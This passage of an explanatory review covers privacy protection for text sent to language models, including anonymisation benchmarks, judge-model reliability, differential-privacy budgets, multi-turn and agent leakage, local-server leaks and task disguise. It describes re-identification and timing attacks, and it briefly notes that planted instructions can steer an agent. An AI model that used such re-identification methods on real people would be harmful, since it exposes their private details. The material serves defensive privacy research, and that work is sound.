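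Utility scores can also depend on the model that reads the text. In *BodhiPromptShield*, placeholders from the learned detector lowered one agent's helpfulness from 2.42 to 2.21 out of 3, and a second agent's from 2.46 to 1.40. With the second agent, these placeholders did no better than dummy values, which scored 1.43, but Presidio's placeholders scored 1.94. The advantage of placeholders over dummy values therefore depends on both the agent and the detector.

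### Counting people instead of words

Recall gives every detail the same weight, but some details identify people far better than others. Suppose a tool removes every identifying detail from a text except a date of birth and a state. Its recall is the same whichever state is named, but the person is easier to identify in a state with fewer residents. If birth dates were spread evenly over 80 years, about 38 of Rhode Island's roughly 1.1 million residents would share that date, compared with over 1,300 of California's roughly 39 million.

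*RAT-Bench* measures how often people can be re-identified from anonymised text. It takes combinations of details from American census survey records and adds invented names, addresses and numbers. A language model writes each profile into a medical conversation, chatbot exchange or meeting transcript that contains five quasi-identifiers and one direct identifier. After an anonymisation tool has processed the text, GPT-4.1 guesses the details. If it guesses the direct identifier correctly, the person counts as re-identified. Otherwise, a statistical model estimates the chance that the correctly guessed details point to the right person in the US population, and the person counts as re-identified if that chance is above one in five.

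The table shows the share of people re-identified when the text gives the details in standard form, in unusual form, or only by implication.

| Method | Standard | Unusual | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| Azure's commercial tool | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's prompt | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Average of 12 tools | 44% | 69% | 28% |
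| Guessing loop, exact list of attributes | 2% | 18% | 18% |
| Guessing loop, Presidio's list | 56% | 84% | 26% |

The last two rows use the same method, the guess-and-rewrite loop of Staab and colleagues, with different lists of what to hide. The method beats every other tool when it is given the exact list that the benchmark tests, but it does worse than the average tool on explicit details when it is given a generic list. A test that provides the list of attributes in advance therefore shows the method's best-case performance.

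Azure's low rates come partly from deleting harmless text, which lowers its BLEU score. BLEU measures how much of the original wording survives, but not whether a model could still answer a question about the text. The benchmark includes only profiles that would be easy to identify from all five quasi-identifiers, so its rates do not describe the average document. The main test used 100 profiles, so differences of a few percentage points could be due to chance.

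Re-identification is the right measure if Marta publishes her letter without her name, but it is of little use for assessing the risk from a provider that already has her name on file.

### Information that survives rewording

Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, measure how much someone could learn about a person from a released collection of sanitised records:

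1. A language model splits each original record into single claims, such as "the patient recently lost her job".
2. The attacker knows three of these claims in paraphrased form.
3. A search program uses them to find the most similar sanitised record.
4. A language model checks how much of the original record's information the sanitised one still contains.

The resulting score runs from 0 (everything remains) to 1 (nothing remains). The researchers compared it with a score based on word overlap, where a higher value also means more privacy. The table shows both scores for patient descriptions from medical exam questions, and a model's accuracy on those questions.

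| Method | Privacy by word overlap | Privacy by meaning | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.15 | 69% |
| Azure's commercial tool | 0.73 | 0.26 | 67% |
| Sanitise, then paraphrase | 0.83 | 0.33 | 67% |
| Guessing loop | 0.81 | 0.53 | 62% |
| Synthetic records | 0.76 | 0.52 | 61% |
| Synthetic records, ε = 1,024 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 42% |
| Description removed | – | – | 44% |

Word overlap gives the untouched records a privacy score of 0.71, which is clearly too high. Much of the error arises because the search matches by words and often finds the wrong record when the clues are paraphrased. A better word-based search lowered the score to 0.28.

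Xin and colleagues conclude from the score of 0.26 that Azure's tool leaves 74 per cent of the information exposed. By the same measure, untouched records expose 85 per cent, so the tool removed very little. But the 74 per cent includes symptoms and test results that the exam question needs, so it is not a share of private facts. The attacker could also infer about 20 per cent of the information from the known claims alone. The tool looks for names and addresses, which exam questions rarely contain.

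The last row of the table shows that the model answers 44 per cent of questions correctly without any patient description. The description raises this to 69 per cent, a gain of only 25 points. The guessing loop's 62 per cent looks close to 69, but it keeps 18 of those 25 points, or 72 per cent of the gain.

### Checking automated measures against people

Both scores in the previous table come from programs, so they need checking against human judgement. Three of the paper's authors rated 580 claims without seeing the model's ratings. Their ratings and the model's had a high rank correlation, which the paper gives as 0.95 in its text and 0.92 in its table.

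*BodhiPromptShield* ran a similar check and got a very different result. It tested whether a reader of a protected record would still learn or confidently infer a given sensitive fact. A 27-billion-parameter model answered this question for 3,564 combinations of fact and method. One author then answered it for 102 of them, 17 for each of six conditions, without knowing the method or the model's answer.

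| Condition | Facts inferable, by the human reader | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100% | 100–100% |
| Presidio, placeholders | 53% | 29–76% |
| Imitation of Casper, surrogates | 41% | 18–65% |
| Learned detector, placeholders | 35% | 12–59% |
| Hand-written rules, placeholders | 24% | 6–47% |

By this count, protection hid about half to three quarters of the facts. The two automated measures showed much less change. The first, word overlap, counts a fact as retained if at least half of its main words remain somewhere in the text. By this measure, on the full set of records, every method retained 83 to 99 per cent of facts except the hand-written rules, which retained 42 per cent.

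The measure can go wrong, as it does with this fact from Marta's letter: "Marta Lindqvist's neurologist wants her off night shifts because of multiple sclerosis". If a program hides her name and illness, four of the eight main words remain ("neurologist", "wants", "night" and "shifts"), so the measure still counts the fact as retained.

The second measure was the model judge. It agreed with the human reader on 58.8 per cent of items, which sounds better than it is, because two raters who often say "yes" will often agree by chance. Cohen's κ corrects for this:

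κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The judge said "inferable" for 81.4 per cent of items and the reader for 57.8 per cent, so

pₑ = 0.814 × 0.578 + 0.186 × 0.422 = 0.549,

and κ = (0.588 − 0.549)/0.451 = 0.09. These percentages imply that the judge marked as inferable 50 of the 59 facts that the reader could infer, but also 33 of the 43 that the reader could not. For word overlap, κ was 0.25.

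A larger judge did better but was still far from a second human reader:

| Judge | Calls the fact inferable | κ with the first reader |
|---|---|---|
| Model, 8 billion parameters | 15% | 0.22 |
| Model, 27 billion | 81% | 0.09 |
| Model, 32 billion | 86% | 0.14 |
| Model, 70 billion | 37% | 0.49 |
| Second human reader | 57% | 0.74 |

The 70-billion-parameter model gave the answer "inferable" much less often than people did, so relying on it would make protection look better than it is. Relying on either of the other two large models would make protection look worse than it is.

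The two papers' results probably differ because the judging tasks differ. Checking whether a record supports a stated claim mostly means comparing two texts, but deciding what a reader could infer requires imagining that reader. The papers also used different statistics. A judge that is consistently too lenient can rank items in the right order and get a high rank correlation, but the disagreements caused by its leniency lower κ.

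The sample has only 102 items, and the difference between Presidio and the learned detector comes from just three facts, so the study does not establish which protects better. The interval of 100 to 100 per cent for unprotected text is also misleading. It has no width because all 17 facts were inferable, but by the rule for tests with no failures, the true rate could be as low as 80 per cent.

The paper's headline range of 24 to 53 per cent also leaves out one protected condition. The reader found 59 facts inferable in total, and the five conditions in the first table account for 43, so 16 of the 17 facts in the sixth condition must have remained inferable. The study is good evidence that some methods hide facts, not just words, and that a judge needs checking, but it is weak evidence about the exact size of the effect.

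A judge model that comes with a benchmark also needs to be checked against human judgments. PrivacyLens uses its own model to decide whether an agent's action leaked a secret. On 120 of these decisions, the model's agreement with two human readers was about κ = 0.5, while the readers' agreement with each other was κ = 0.92. This check did not cover the model's helpfulness ratings.

### Why ε values cannot be compared directly

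Readers can interpret an ε only if they know what change in the input it covers. That change may be one word, one unit of distance between words or, as in the synthetic medical records, one whole record in a model's training data.

*Just Rewrite It Again* (Meisenbacher and Matthes, 2024) tested two systems on the same Yelp reviews, but their ε values apply to different units of text. DP-BART adds noise to a list of numbers that represents a whole document, so its ε covers the document. DP-Prompt paraphrases the text, and its ε applies to each word it generates. The table shows how well a classifier identified the author of each review, as an F1 score in per cent. The classifier scored 95 on the original reviews, and always naming the most frequent author would score about 18.

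| System | ε | Attacker trained on ordinary reviews | Attacker trained on processed reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-BART | 625 per document | 26 | 50 |
| DP-BART | 1,875 per document | 22 | 71 |
| DP-Prompt | 137 per word | 18 | 19 |
| DP-Prompt | 206 per word | 20 | 19 |

DP-Prompt's ε of 137 per word adds up to 13,700 for a 100-word paraphrase. That is over seven times DP-BART's larger budget, yet DP-Prompt hid the author almost completely, partly because its paraphrases are often much shorter and so contain fewer clues.

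Measured protection can therefore be good even when ε is very large. In the more extreme case of the synthetic medical records, ε was 1,024, which allows a probability ratio with 445 digits and so guarantees nothing useful. Training with that budget still raised the privacy score from 0.52 to 0.90, but it also made the records so poor that the model answered more questions correctly without them.

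A tester comparing two systems should run the same attacks and tasks on both and report each ε with the unit it covers. The result depends on which attacks the tester chooses.

### How the choice of attacker changes the result

The two attackers in the Yelp test can lead to opposite conclusions. Meisenbacher and Matthes trained a second model to turn DP-BART's output back into ordinary reviews, and applied it to the output produced at ε = 1,875. The attacker trained on ordinary reviews then scored 40 instead of 22, which suggested that this step harmed privacy, but the attacker trained on processed text scored 48 instead of 71, which suggested that it helped. The attacker trained on processed text was stronger both before and after this step, so its result matters more.

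The attacker's prior knowledge matters just as much. Xin and colleagues varied which three claims from a medical record the attacker had and counted how often the search found the right record. After the guessing loop, the search succeeded 39 per cent of the time with the first three claims and 64 per cent with the last three. The first claims usually give age and sex, which the loop removes, while the last are often laboratory results, which it leaves. On unprotected records, the choice of claims made almost no difference.

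An attacker model can also refuse to guess personal details. *RAT-Bench* used GPT-4.1 because GPT-5 often refused. Counting refusals as failed attacks would make the anonymisation tool look more protective than it is, because a real attacker would use a different model.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch Theorem for Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference*, try to prove that every method of randomising prompts has to trade privacy against utility. They define two quantities:

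- **Leakage** is how closely an attacker can reconstruct the prompt's tokens from the protected version, minus how closely they could do so from an unrelated prompt.
- **Utility loss** is the expected quality of the result with the original prompt, minus the expected quality with the protected one.

Let P be the distribution of original prompts, P′ that of protected prompts and Q that of unrelated prompts. The total variation distance TV between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The theorem states that

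(C₂/C₁) · leakage + utility loss ≥ C₂ · TV(P, Q).

The proof combines two bounds. Leakage is at least C₁ · TV(P′, Q), so low leakage requires protected prompts (P′) that look like unrelated ones (Q). Utility loss is at least C₂ · TV(P, P′), so high utility requires protected prompts that look like the originals (P). If P and Q are far apart, P′ cannot be close to both. With the invented values C₁ = 0.5, C₂ = 0.1 and TV(P, Q) = 1, the bounds together give 0.2 · leakage + utility loss ≥ 0.1. A method with no leakage then loses at least 0.1 of utility, while one with a leakage of 0.5 may lose none.

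The result depends on strong assumptions. C₂ is half of a constant α, which must be positive. This requires that at most half of the protected prompts give results within α of the best possible. The theorem therefore assumes that protection makes at least half of the prompts noticeably worse in order to prove that protection reduces usefulness.

This assumption fails when the answer does not depend on the hidden value. If a program replaces only Marta's name before translation and restores it afterwards, every protected prompt can yield as good a translation as the original, so no positive α exists and the theorem does not apply.

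A second assumption, in the examples that Zhang and colleagues give, is that the attacker's average error shrinks towards zero over repeated attempts. No attacker can achieve this when a program has replaced a card number with a random one.

The definition of leakage also treats all tokens alike. If Marta's sanitised letter still contains "write to my manager asking for day work", those words count as leakage even though she does not mind the provider reading them. The theorem therefore does not rule out hiding the sensitive words without losing usefulness, provided the harmless ones stay readable. Zhang and colleagues also exclude encrypted computation from the theorem.

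One experiment tested the trade-off by running InferDPT on news articles at 24 privacy budgets. Utility loss fell as leakage rose, but leakage reached only about 0.006 out of a maximum of 1, and the experiment did not estimate the theorem's constants. The results show a trade-off for one method on one task, as earlier experiments had already done, and do not test the general claim.

### One letter, two tasks

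Suppose Marta wants a French translation of her letter and, separately, advice on whether she can afford to take day work at 90% of her current pay. The table compares three ways of protecting the letter. All figures are invented for illustration.

| Protection | Facts a reader learns at least roughly, out of 5 | Usefulness for translation, out of 10 | Usefulness for advice, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
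| Placeholders | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Surrogates | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Generalisation | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Surrogates work best for the translation. French has different words for a male and a female inspector, and the model can choose between them from a name such as "Anna Berg" but not from [PERSON_1]. To restore her real illness, her program still needs the French term and has to correct the grammar around it, since "d'épilepsie" becomes "de sclérose en plaques". Generalisation works worst because the French letter would give a salary range and a vague description of the illness, neither of which is in the original.

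The order is reversed for the advice. A salary range lets the model give rough but accurate advice, while a surrogate salary and illness lead to advice that does not fit her. Placeholders limit the model to general remarks about budgeting.

Averaging the two usefulness scores would hide the difference between tasks. Generalisation has the highest average, 6 against 5 for each of the others, but it is the worst choice for the translation. It is better to set a limit on leakage first, test each option against the strongest attacker available, and then choose the option that is most useful for the task from those that pass. If Marta accepts that a reader may learn four facts in rough form, she should use surrogates for the translation and generalisation for the advice. If she accepts only two, the best remaining option for the advice scores 3 out of 10, and she should probably ask a model on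 her own machine instead.

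## Conversations and agents that reuse the protected text

So far, Marta has sent one letter once, but in a conversation her program usually resends the earlier messages with every new one. An agent, a language model that carries out a task by running searches and operating other software, also copies parts of her text into other systems. A replacement that protects a single prompt may protect less each time Marta or an agent reuses the text.

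### Linking messages through stand-ins

A stand-in that never changes lets the provider link messages. If Marta is "Anna Berg" in every conversation for a year, the provider can collect everything Anna Berg has asked, and one message that reveals Marta's real name links all the others to her. Using a new name in every message prevents this but makes the conversation harder for the model to follow. If Anna Berg asks for a letter and the next message asks for a shorter version of Clara Holm's letter, the model may assume they are two people.

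The usual compromise, as in *Veil-Then-Reveal*, is to keep the same stand-in throughout a conversation and change it for the next, though the conversations can still be linked if the user has the same account each time. Numbered placeholders do not link conversations by themselves, since the first name in any user's conversation becomes [PERSON_1]. But if an agent saves a note about [PERSON_1] and the numbering restarts the next day, it may apply the note to someone else.

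### Four messages from Marta

Suppose Marta spreads her story over four messages in one conversation. The third column gives a running risk score, explained below. The last column shows what the provider can still read if her program replaces her name, employer, salary and illness with placeholders.

| Message | New detail | Score | Still readable with placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| I'm Marta Lindqvist. How do I ask for different shifts? | Name | 0.60 | The writer wants different shifts |
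| I'm the only crane inspector at Corran Shipyard. Could they refuse? | Employer | 1.17 | The writer is the only crane inspector at their workplace |
| I earn £38,400. Could I live on a tenth less? | Salary | 2.40 | The writer's pay may fall by a tenth |
| I have multiple sclerosis, and my neurologist wants me off nights. Should I say so? | Illness | 4.47 | A neurologist wants the writer off nights |

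The second message gives her job and the fourth mentions her neurologist. A colleague would learn little from either message alone, but together they reveal that the shipyard's crane inspector is seeing a neurologist.

The score comes from Panjwani (2026), in *CAMP*, who proposes a program that tracks personal details across a whole conversation. Each type of detail v has a weight w(v), and the score is

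Σ w(v) · (1 + 0.3 · deg(v)),

where deg(v) is the number of other types that have appeared so far. The weights are 0.60 for a name, 0.30 for an employer, 0.60 for a salary and 0.85 for a medical condition. After Marta's third message the weights add up to 1.5, and each type has two others alongside it, so the score is 1.5 × 1.6 = 2.40. Once the score reaches a threshold, 2.0 in the main test, CAMP replaces the details throughout the conversation with surrogates and restores them in the answers. It blocks a few types, such as card numbers, from the start.

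This protection comes too late for Marta's first two messages, which CAMP sends unchanged. The provider already has her name and employer, and can compare the old and new versions of the conversation to see which false name is hers. In four synthetic conversations, CAMP began masking details between the second and fifth turns. Panjwani reports that CAMP exposed no types of personal detail, compared with three to six for Presidio, but that count must leave out the details CAMP had already sent. The comparison is also puzzling because Presidio can mask a name in a single message, and CAMP relies on Presidio to find the details. Masking every detected value from the first message onward would expose less than CAMP does.

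The score could still be useful as a warning, although it ignores clues such as "neurologist".

*PlanTwin* (2026) instead sets a limit in advance on what an agent's remote planner may learn about each object. Revealing a field uses up an amount w of that limit, calibrated so that the number of objects matching the revealed fields is divided by at most e^w. If 10,000 objects match at first and the limit is 3, at least 10,000 · e⁻³, or about 498, will always match. When an object reaches its limit, the program withholds it or refuses to reveal more of its fields. After 58 tasks in the paper's test, the program was withholding several objects, so a long session can leave the planner with less information.

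Follow-up questions can also draw out details. *Say Something Else* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied messages that a model drafts to other people, such as a manager or partner, rather than prompts to a provider. A second model played the recipient and asked two ordinary follow-up questions. An attacker guessed a private fact exactly more often from the whole exchange than from the first reply alone. The rate rose by 11.8 percentage points when the drafts used vague wording, 8.3 when they left the fact out, 3.9 when they used a consistent invented fact, and 6.2 with no protection.

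Vague answers prompted questions, and the drafting models then tended to give answers closer to the truth. A remote model could get Marta to reveal more in the same way, by asking which "long-term condition" she has. Although the rise was small for invented facts, leaving the fact out still leaked least with all seven drafting models, by a score that also gave half credit for guessing the right category.

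Sending less of the earlier conversation limits the build-up. In *Privacy Guard & Token Parsimony by Prompt and Context Handling and LLM Routing*, Langiu (2026) has a local model condense the earlier conversation before it is sent, but projects the benefit over many turns rather than measuring it. Condensing also does not reliably remove secrets. In a test on 1,000 single prompts, a model with 7 billion parameters left 12.9 per cent of the planted secrets in place, all of them in long, untidy technical documents such as server logs.

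### Noise on a number that is sent again

Reusing a stand-in for a name lets the provider link the texts it appears in, but when numbers are hidden with noise, drawing fresh noise each time is the greater risk, because the provider can combine the noisy readings (the privacy budgets add up). Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) tested this on measurements from an American health survey in *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents*. The attacker knew how the noise worked and looked for the true value that best explained all the readings. Its average error fell from 21.8 per cent with one reading to 6.2 per cent with 16. When it also knew how common each value was in the population, the error fell from 10.2 to 3.2 per cent.

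Adding separate noise to a calculated number, such as a body mass index, gives the attacker another noisy reading of the values behind it, as it does with monthly and annual salaries. Some formulas make the leak much worse. If x can range from 1 to 100, a change from 1 to 2 covers about a hundredth of that range, but 1/x falls from 1 to 0.5, about half of its range. Noise scaled to the range of 1/x therefore does little to hide the change.

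Anshumaan and colleagues' program, RootGuard, adds noise to each original value once, stores the result and calculates everything else from it. Asking again returns the same number, so the attacker learns nothing new. For the same total privacy budget, RootGuard was also more accurate than adding fresh noise each time, because it uses the whole budget on a few original values. At ε = 0.1 per release, the medical scores calculated from its numbers were off by 7.8 per cent on average, compared with 20.3 per cent with fresh noise. Its main theorem has the same flaw as Preempt's, but the protection against repeated requests follows from the rule on later processing, not from that theorem.

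Reusing the noisy number makes it a stable stand-in for the real one, so two services that both receive a salary of £37,912 can suspect that it belongs to the same person. Adding separate noise for each service would avoid the match, but services that cooperate could then combine the two values to better estimate the real salary.

### One value's path through an agent

Suppose Marta asks an agent to look up the rules on night work and send her request through the shipyard's staff website. Without protection, her illness could end up in four places:

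1. **The search query**, perhaps "multiple sclerosis night shift rights", which goes to a search company.
2. **The agent's memory**, which may keep most of her message for later tasks.
3. **The tool call**, the structured instruction that fills in the form on the website.
4. **The log**, which may copy all of these.

An agent can copy sensitive text into search queries, memory and tool calls. Different companies may run these systems and keep the text for different lengths of time. *BodhiPromptShield* measured this copying with a scripted agent and 300 AI4Privacy documents. Without protection, 48.7 per cent of the sensitive spans appeared in search queries, 100 per cent in memory and 74.8 per cent in tool calls. Memory had the highest share because the agent copied the most text into it. Replacing the spans before the agent starts protects all three, since the agent then has only the sanitised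 text to copy. With the learned detector, the share in memory fell to 3.4 per cent.

A real agent also reads new text as it works. If the staff website returns "Thank you, Marta Lindqvist", that text has to go through the detector before it reaches the remote model.

### When to restore the values

The staff website needs Marta's real name, but the search and the memory do not. A program can restore the values early, while the agent is still planning, or late, in the final action that needs them. *BodhiPromptShield* compared the two on 200 PrivacyLens tasks, using the same detector and mapping table:

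| Measure | Late restoration | Early restoration |
|---|---|---|
| Protected values readable in the released context | 1.6% | 51.0% |
| Identifiers in the agent's action, before final restoration | 2.7% | 4.8% |
| Helpfulness, out of 3 | 2.26 | 2.15 |

The large difference in the first row comes partly from the test's design. The measure counts real values in the text that the protection program gives the agent, and early restoration puts them there. The result would be the same whatever the agent did next, so it shows how much the systems along the way could read but is not evidence about the agent's behaviour.

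The second row depends on what the agent wrote. Both versions ran the same tasks, so *BodhiPromptShield* could compare them task by task. The difference was 2.1 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.8 to 3.6. Real identifiers appeared in 16 of the 200 actions with late restoration and 29 with early restoration. With a second agent, the difference was similar, at 2.6 points.

Late restoration did not measurably reduce helpfulness. The paper reports a 0.11-point loss, but its table gives late restoration the higher score, and the intervals overlap. Restoring the real values only at the final action is therefore the better default, though it did not measurably reduce how often the agent disclosed secrets in different words. Replacement does not stop planted instructions from steering an agent, but the attacker may steal a placeholder instead of the real value.

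### The mapping table as a target

Late restoration means keeping the mapping table for as long as the agent works, and anyone who steals the table does not need to guess the hidden words. *BodhiPromptShield* describes a design with a separate table for each session and simulates what an attacker would gain from different leaks:

| What leaks | Values recovered from that session | Values recovered from other sessions |
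|---|---|---|
| Stand-ins or the restoration log | 0% | 0% |
| Half of one session's table | 50% | 0% |
| One session's whole table | 100% | 0% |
| One session's restoration credential | 100% | 0% |
| The master secret | 100% | 100% |

These figures follow from the design and do not measure how well a working system resists theft. They still show that separating sessions helps, because only theft of the master secret would expose every session. Preempt's permanent key carries a risk similar to the master secret's.

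The design keeps the table out of prompts, search indexes and general logs, and encrypts it on disk. Credentials expire quickly and work for one session only, and the program deletes the table soon after the task ends. The log of restorations contains no original values, but if it leaked, it could still help someone link tasks.

### Does text stay private on the user's own machine?

The original letter, the detector and the mapping table all depend on the user's machine being safe. *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, from September 2026, tested popular software for running models locally and found several ways for prompts to leak. It detected no prompts leaving the machine over the network during the monitored sessions, so the risk is in how the text is handled on the machine or on a shared server.

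Each request left 13 or 14 readable copies of the prompt in the server program's memory. Running part of the model on a graphics card did not prevent this, and copies were still there after ten idle seconds. After the program closed, the researchers found no copies in the areas they checked.

The tested installation of LM Studio wrote prompts to an unencrypted log, where they remained readable days later. Turning off the "logSensitiveData" setting and restarting stopped this. The researchers found no saved prompts in the Ollama files they examined.

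The llama.cpp server can save conversations and reload them. When this option was on, a user with a valid key could load another user's conversation in all 200 trials, and the model then repeated the other user's secret in 126 of them.

A server can answer faster when a prompt begins with words it has recently processed. With one model, this cut the time to the first token from 1,150 milliseconds to 47. Another user can therefore test a guess about how someone's prompt began by sending it and timing the response. The difference was just as clear over a real internet connection.

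For Marta, who uses her laptop alone, the log and the leftover copies in memory matter most. An attacker would need to run a program under her user account to reach them. She can turn off the log and close the model software after use. A clinic whose staff share one model server also has to keep users' saved conversations separate, which a server password does not do.

### Hiding the purpose of a request

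Even perfect replacement leaves the purpose of a request visible. *Ask Without Telling*, also from September 2026, gives the example of a health authority that asks how to divide scarce medical supplies among hospitals. The request still suggests a public-health emergency after every name and number is removed.

The paper's method, PriCon, turns the task into a different problem with the same solution. Suppose three hospitals need 8, 5 and 7 units, and only 10 are available. A small model inside the trust boundary describes a network whose points represent the number of units handed out so far. A link from 0 to 6 represents giving six units to the first hospital, and its length reflects that hospital's remaining shortage. The remote model receives only the problem of finding the shortest route through a communications network, and explains how to solve it. The user's machine applies that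 method to the real numbers. The shortest route is 0 → 6 → 8 → 10, so the hospitals receive 6, 2 and 2 units.

In a test on 100 tasks, the remote model tried to identify the setting of each task, the kind of problem, or both. The table shows how often its first guess was right and the cost of each method.

| Protection | First guess right | Rounds with the remote model | Tokens used, in millions |
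|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive values removed | 93–99% | 1 | 0.3–0.4 |
| Real request hidden among 20 decoys | 3–30% | 36–40 | 11–13 |
| PriCon, setting and problem disguised | 0% | 7 | 2.3–2.5 |

Follow-up questions can reveal the real task behind the invented problem, for example if the local model gets stuck and sends a question about why a hospital received too little. PriCon therefore phrases each follow-up in terms of the invented problem and checks it before sending it.

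The zero is a good result against a model that only reads the exchange, but an attacker trained on pairs of real and disguised tasks might do better. The test used GPT-4o mini, which runs on OpenAI's servers, as one of its "local" models, so it does not show that a model on a laptop could do the rewriting. Every method in the test, including sending the original task, solved all the problems, so the test may have been too easy to reveal a loss of quality.

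The method also works only when a task's structure can be separated from its subject. *Ask Without Telling* gives questions about a particular medication as a case where this fails. Marta could disguise a budgeting problem, but to get a letter asking for day work, she has to tell the model what the letter is for.
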